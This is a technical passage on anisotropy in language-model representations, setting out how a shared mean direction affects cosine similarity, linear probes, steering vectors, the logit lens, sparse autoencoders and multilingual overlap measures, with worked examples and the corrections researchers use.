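In real models, cosines can rank sentence pairs fairly well even when they are close to 1. Wagh and Singh compared cosines with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. For RoBERTa's sentence averages, the average cosine was 0.984, but the cosines still had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the ratings. Among the sets of vectors taken from Mamba, the average cosine didn't predict how well the cosines ranked the pairs. One set with an average cosine of 0.9999 had a rank correlation of 0.32, while another with an average of 0.997 had 0.24.

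### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property from w · x + b, where researchers fit the weights w and the bias b to labelled examples. A shared vector makes no difference to what such a probe can express, because

w · x + b = w · (x − m) + (b + w · m)

Any probe on the raw vectors therefore has an equivalent on the centred vectors, with the same weights and a different bias. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this as long as it doesn't apply to the bias. A probe without a bias can use m as a substitute, because adding b₀m/‖m‖² to its weights adds a constant b₀ to every prediction.

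The stretch of the cloud matters more than its shift. In a least-squares probe, a ridge penalty of strength α multiplies the weight along a principal component with variance σ² by

σ² / (σ² + α)

With α = 0.1, this leaves 91% of the weight on a component with a variance of 1 but only 9% on one with a variance of 0.01. A probe can therefore miss information in low-variance directions.

A shared vector can also slow a probe's training by gradient descent. In the 19-to-1 example with 1,000 dimensions, the individual parts have a variance of about 0.001 per dimension, and the squared error curves about 20,000 times as steeply along the shared direction as along the others. Since the steepest direction limits the step size, the probe may need tens of thousands of steps to learn from the rest. Centring reduces the ratio to about 1,000, and scaling the centred vectors to unit variance brings it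 to 1.

Wagh and Singh trained a probe on Mamba's raw recurrent state to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With each of three random seeds, the probe put all 1,043 test sentences in the majority class, including the 322 that belonged to the other class. They argue that these nearly parallel states were practically constant, so the probe had nothing to learn from.

But a probe on the same kind of state identified the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy, though with only one seed, so the states can't have been effectively constant. They may contain less usable information about grammar, or the probe's training may have been poorly conditioned. Wagh and Singh found that training became unstable without a LayerNorm in front of the probe. That LayerNorm leaves the shared vector in place, so it probably helped by normalising the scale. Centring the states and scaling each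 coordinate before training would directly test whether poor conditioning was the problem.

Holmström and colleagues provide evidence that a high average cosine needn't harm a probe. They trained regularised linear probes to identify which of ten languages a representation came from. On the full, unscaled hidden states, accuracy was at least 96% in every layer of every model, including layers with average cosines of 0.99. They trained the probes with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss and so is less affected by poor conditioning than plain gradient descent.

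### Steering by a difference of means

Steering, which Roh and colleagues used to raise accuracy, adds a vector v to a model's representations:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. As in that experiment, v is usually the difference between the average representations of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as happy and sad sentences. If the averages are m + f₊ and m + f₋, the difference is f₊ − f₋. The shared vector cancels, whatever its length.

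*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this works in UniAR, a strongly anisotropic 8-billion-parameter model that generates both text and images with the same weights. In its middle layers, the average cosine similarity is 0.75 between two random text tokens, 0.74 between two random image tokens, and 0.65 between a text token and an image token.

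One study computed steering vectors for eight concepts from 100 contrasting pairs each, once from sentences and once from images. In the middle layers, vectors from sentences had on average 84% as much effect on images as vectors from images did, while vectors from images had 74% as much effect on text as vectors from sentences did. A vector made from happy and sad sentences can thus make the people in an image look happier.

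The happy–sad vector from text and the one from images had a cosine of 0.47, even though the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. For comparison, cosines between random directions had a standard deviation of 0.016. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average within one medium removes what all tokens share, as well as what all image tokens or all text tokens share, and leaves the change that the two media have in common.

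The difference of means has a weakness unrelated to the shared vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it equals the average of the differences within pairs. It therefore represents the individual pairs well only if their differences are similar. If the differences all have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.64 with each other, their mean has length 0.8. At an average cosine of 0.04, its length is only 0.2. Here a researcher wants a high average cosine, because the differences' shared direction represents the concept.

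When a steering vector is computed from weighted averages, a multiple of m remains in it if the weights on the two sides add up to different totals. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to prompts on which the model's output favours one concept more strongly. It avoids the leftover multiple of m by first subtracting the mean representation of neutral prompts.

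### Steering by a raw mean

Some behaviours have no natural opposite. A researcher who wants a model to write fantasy stories can average its representations of such stories, but it isn't clear what to subtract from that average. If each representation is m + f plus noise, where m is shared by all text and f is specific to fantasy stories, the average is m + f, and most of it may be m.

In the 19-to-1 example, a token with representation m + e can be steered with strength 3 towards a feature f, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to both m and e. Adding 3f gives a vector with a squared length of 29, of which the feature makes up 31%. Adding 3(m + f) instead gives a squared length of 314, of which the feature makes up only 3%. The next LayerNorm rescales the vector, so the extra copies of m leave both the feature and the token's own content much smaller.

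Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, propose subtracting the average over a sample of ordinary training text:

v = μ_target − μ_training

They compared steering with and without this subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on six simple tasks, including naming a country's capital and translating an English word into French. They gave the model no examples in the prompt and instead added an average representation of prompts that did contain examples. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from the capital and translation tasks, and the other four improved only slightly.

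A raw average is also much longer than a centred one, so part of the difference could come from stronger steering. The group's experiment on toxic comments is less open to this objection because they searched for the best settings for each method. They steered GPT-2 Small with an average over "loving" texts, and the centred average made the model's continuations less toxic and more positive than the raw one did.

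Mean-centring helped at only some layers of GPT-J. Differences in anisotropy between layers didn't predict the gain, although Jorgensen and colleagues had expected the largest gains where anisotropy was strongest. Mean-centring always cancels m, but its practical value also depends on how later layers respond to the steering vector.

### Reading intermediate layers through the unembedding matrix

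The "logit lens" multiplies a representation from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Leaving aside the final normalisation, token i with unembedding vector uᵢ gets the score

uᵢ · (m + f) = uᵢ · m + uᵢ · f

The first term is the same for every input. If m adds 10 to the score of "enormous" and 2 to that of "magical", and f adds 0 and 3 respectively, "enormous" scores higher, 10 to 5. Without m, "magical" scores higher, 3 to 0.

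Jorgensen and colleagues found this effect in layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. They averaged the representations of fantasy, science fiction and sports stories separately and listed the top five tokens for each average. The three lists were identical: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After mean-centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports list "victorious" and "cheering".

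The distortion is probably smaller for a single token, because averaging over a whole dataset shrinks everything that differs between tokens but leaves m at full length. Subtracting m automatically in every layer would also be wrong. At the output, the first term contributes to the model's actual predictions, for instance as a baseline for common words. In a middle layer, it may come from a vector that the last layers remove, as the late drop in average cosine suggests. A version called the tuned lens learns a separate linear map and bias for each layer, and the bias could correct for such a vector. No published experiment seems to have measured how much of the tuned lens's benefit comes from this correction.

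### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild each representation from a few active features out of a large learned set. A common form is

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c),  x̂ = b + W_dec z

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z holds the activity of each feature, and b and c are learned biases. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² together with a penalty that keeps most of z at zero.

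The bias b can represent the shared vector m. Without it, one or more features would have to be active on every token to reproduce m, and a researcher might mistake them for meaningful features. The shared vector can also inflate the autoencoder's reconstruction score. In the 19-to-1 example, an autoencoder that outputs m for every token accounts for 95% of the squared length but carries no information about any token. Measuring the error against the variance around the mean instead gives this autoencoder a score of 0.

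The bias does not correct for high-variance directions. In the stretched cloud from earlier, with a variance of 9,000 along one direction and 1 along each of the 999 others, reproducing the long direction reduces the average squared error by 9,000, compared with 999 for all the others combined. Training therefore concentrates on the long direction first and may use several features to represent small differences along it.

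Whitening makes the variance equal in all directions before training. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports improvements of 7.3% in the accuracy of probes that use only a few features, 54% in removing spurious correlations and 372% in changing one property without disturbing others. The 372% may partly reflect a low starting value. Researchers also have to undo the scaling before they put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model, which can enlarge errors. In the stretched cloud, an error of 0.1 along the long direction grows to 9.5.

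Whitening both centres and rescales the data, so these results don't show which of the two helps. No experiment seems to isolate the effect of the bias b.

### Four measures of what languages share

Multilingual models seem to represent the same content in partly the same way across languages, and researchers have invented several measures of this overlap. Holmström and colleagues tested four of these measures on 21 base models from the BLOOM, OPT, XGLM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran 1,012 sentences in ten languages through each model. As described earlier, the average cosines in these models were mostly above 0.85 at mid-depth.

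The four measures work as follows:

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes two matrices X and Y, with one averaged vector per sentence in each language. It subtracts each column's mean and computes ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) correlates each coordinate's values on the sentences in one language with its values on their translations. It then averages the absolute correlations.
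- GMM dominance keeps only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens and counts how many tokens fit another language's Gaussian better than their own.
- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. B is the share of a language's tokens with at least three other languages among their neighbours, and R is the share of the other languages that appear among any of its tokens' neighbours. The score is 2BR/(B + R), averaged over languages.

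To check the measures against behaviour, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned every model on five tasks in English and tested it in up to nine other languages. A model whose languages share representations should carry over more of what it learned to those languages. The last column of the table gives the p-value from shuffling the results only among models of the same family.

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | After controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | p-value within families |
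|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

Only ILO passed every check. ANC separated good families from bad ones but didn't reliably rank the models within a family. The evidence is limited because the 21 models come from only five families, so they are far from independent. ILO also measures how closely languages mix, which is similar to what transfer requires. Without the five mostly English OPT models, ILO's correlation fell to 0.78 and ANC's to 0.64.

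### Why two of the measures failed

GMM dominance failed to distinguish XGLM-4.5B from OPT-6.7B. Both scored 0.03, although XGLM transferred much better to other languages (0.55 against 0.41) and had a far higher ILO. XGLM's variance is spread over more than a thousand components, and the languages stay separable in that large space even though many tokens have neighbours from other languages.

In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, the measure had the opposite problem. In the layers where it was highest, two components were enough to hold 98% of the variance, so the measure covered only a plane and excluded thousands of other dimensions. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language from each part. Accuracy was at chance in the plane but 96% to 99% in the excluded dimensions, so the models still distinguished the languages there.

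The scores are consistent with this explanation. If ten languages overlap completely, a token fits its own language best only one time in ten, so GMM dominance should be about 0.9. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 and SmolLM3 0.89. Instruction tuning reduced the number of components in BLOOM-560M from 20 to 2 and raised GMM dominance from 0.21 to 0.84, but it raised ILO only from 0.25 to 0.37.

Massive activations could be responsible for the two dominant components if the sample included each sentence's first token. The plane spanned by these components would then mainly separate first tokens from all others and give a probe no information about language. In SmolLM3, the effect extends from layer 1 to layer 28 of 36, roughly the range expected for massive activations. Holmström and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but repeating their analysis without first tokens would show whether the anisotropy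 is present among ordinary tokens.

Their explanation for CKA is less convincing. They argue that the shared direction inflates CKA, which would account for its narrow range of 0.58 to 0.73 across the 21 models. But their formula subtracts the mean of every column, which completely removes a constant shift. CKA is sensitive to the stretch instead. It weights each direction by its variance and squares the result, so in the stretched cloud a single direction would determine almost the entire score. If that direction encoded something like sentence length, translations would have similar values along it in any model. This account can't easily explain OPT's CKA scores, because OPT's tokens have no such dominant direction.

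A constant shift doesn't affect ANC, because a correlation subtracts each coordinate's mean. ILO uses raw cosines, but subtracting the mean changes it noticeably only when it is computed from sentence averages. Even the sentence-average version had a correlation of 0.93 with transfer, slightly higher than the token version. So a shift can inflate a measure's values without making the measure worse at comparing models.

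### Four corrections and what they discard

Mean-centring subtracts the average representation:

x′ = x − μ

Subtracting the mean loses only one vector, which a researcher can store and add back. The difficulty is choosing which texts to average over. Zeng and colleagues scaled UniAR's text and image vectors to length 1, then subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. The average cosine fell from 0.75 to 0.17 between text tokens, from 0.74 to 0.16 between image tokens, and from 0.65 to −0.17 between a text token and an image token.

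These numbers are nearly symmetric because subtracting the midpoint leaves the two means equally long and pointing in opposite directions. From the raw cosines, the squared length of each remaining mean is (0.75 + 0.74 − 2 × 0.65)/4, or about 0.05. A centred vector has a squared length of about 0.30, which gives cosines of about ±0.16. The remaining similarity therefore reflects the gap between text and images. Subtracting each medium's own mean would have brought all three averages close to 0 and hidden the gap. Likewise, centring each language separately removes the average difference between languages.

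A second method removes the top principal components after centring. Mu and Viswanath (2018) introduced it for static word embeddings, and Jorgensen and colleagues name it as the inspiration for their own. With u₁, …, u_D for the top D components,

x′ = (x − μ) − Σₖ (uₖ · (x − μ)) uₖ

Removing those D directions deletes everything along them, so the result depends on what they encode. In Godoy Ortiz's work, removing them made similarities of meaning clearer, but in the experiment by Coskun and colleagues, it deleted the model's answer.

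Whitening keeps all the directions but divides each by its standard deviation. If the columns of U are the principal components and Λ is the diagonal matrix of their variances,

x′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

Whitening can be reversed as long as no variance is zero, so it loses no information. But it gives every direction the same variance, so any method based on distances or cosines then treats them all alike. If a direction contains only noise with a variance of 0.0001, whitening multiplies that noise by 100. The standardising used for outlier coordinates also gives each coordinate the same variance, but it doesn't remove the correlations between them.

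The table shows how these three corrections affect the average absolute cosine between random pairs in the flat-shift and stretched clouds from earlier and in a new cloud. The new cloud has two equal clusters with centres 31.6 units from the origin in opposite directions, plus noise of variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions.

| Correction | Flat shift | Stretched | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
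| None | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Mean-centring | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Mean-centring and removing the top component | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Whitening | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Centring removes the shift and preserves the clusters. Whitening and removing the top component both eliminate the stretch, but they also erase the clusters from the cosine similarities, because neither method distinguishes unwanted variation from a meaningful contrast. A linear probe could still separate the clusters perfectly after whitening, but not at all after removal of the top component.

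The fourth approach changes training instead of the finished representations. The penalty that Gao and colleagues used for word vectors has the form

L′ = L + γ · (average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j)

where L is the ordinary loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Coupled Adam changes the optimiser for a similar purpose. Both prevent a shared direction from forming in the word vectors, so there is no stored mean to add back. If the model would have used that direction, for instance to give frequent words a baseline score, it has to find another way.

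### The dispute over harm

The evidence that correcting anisotropy helps comes mostly from similarity tasks. Holmström and colleagues report that Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) and Hämmerl and colleagues (2023) made the representations of multilingual models more isotropic after training, and that cosine similarity then matched meaning better across languages. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising the representations improved agreement with human similarity ratings. In all these cases, the researchers computed similarity directly from the vectors, without a trained component that could learn to ignore a dominant direction.

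Other tasks show little or no harm. According to Holmström and colleagues, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that anisotropy has only a limited effect on how well sentence representations work for clustering. One possible reason is that many clustering methods use the distance between two points, and

(x − m) − (y − m) = x − y

so a shared vector has no effect on them. Holmström and colleagues' own results point the same way. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 transferred best to other languages, and they were also the most anisotropic models by both of the study's diagnostics.

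Holmström and colleagues cite Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) for the finding that making representations less isotropic during fine-tuning can improve performance, and Mickus and colleagues (2024) on the conflict between isotropy and clusters. The two-cluster cloud illustrates both points. Its IsoScore is only about 0.003 because one direction holds half of the variance, but a classifier needs that direction to tell the clusters apart. Training a model to sort texts into a few classes should push the classes apart along a few directions, which lowers isotropy.

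In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is, based on five Transformer models and 22 numerical datasets. They model forecasting as a step that follows the softmax scores and uses only those above certain thresholds. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so in this model, lowering all the scores far enough would make the forecast useless without changing the training loss.

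That problem affects only methods that read the raw scores. A language model's next-token predictions depend on the probabilities, which stay the same. The experiments also varied the data, the context length and the architecture, each of which could affect isotropy and forecasting accuracy separately. The results support isotropy as an indicator of accuracy in such models, but they don't show that raising isotropy would improve forecasts.

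The dominant direction may contain useful information. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to predict when a language model should abstain because it doesn't know the answer. They combine three signals: how much the MLPs contribute to a token's vector, how far they rotate it, and how well their contribution aligns with the dominant anisotropic direction. They treat close alignment as a sign that the model is using relevant knowledge. Across six datasets, when the model didn't abstain, its answers were correct 75% of the time on average, more than with any competing method. This result is for all three signals combined, so the direction's own contribution could be small. But the third signal can't be computed if that direction has already been removed.
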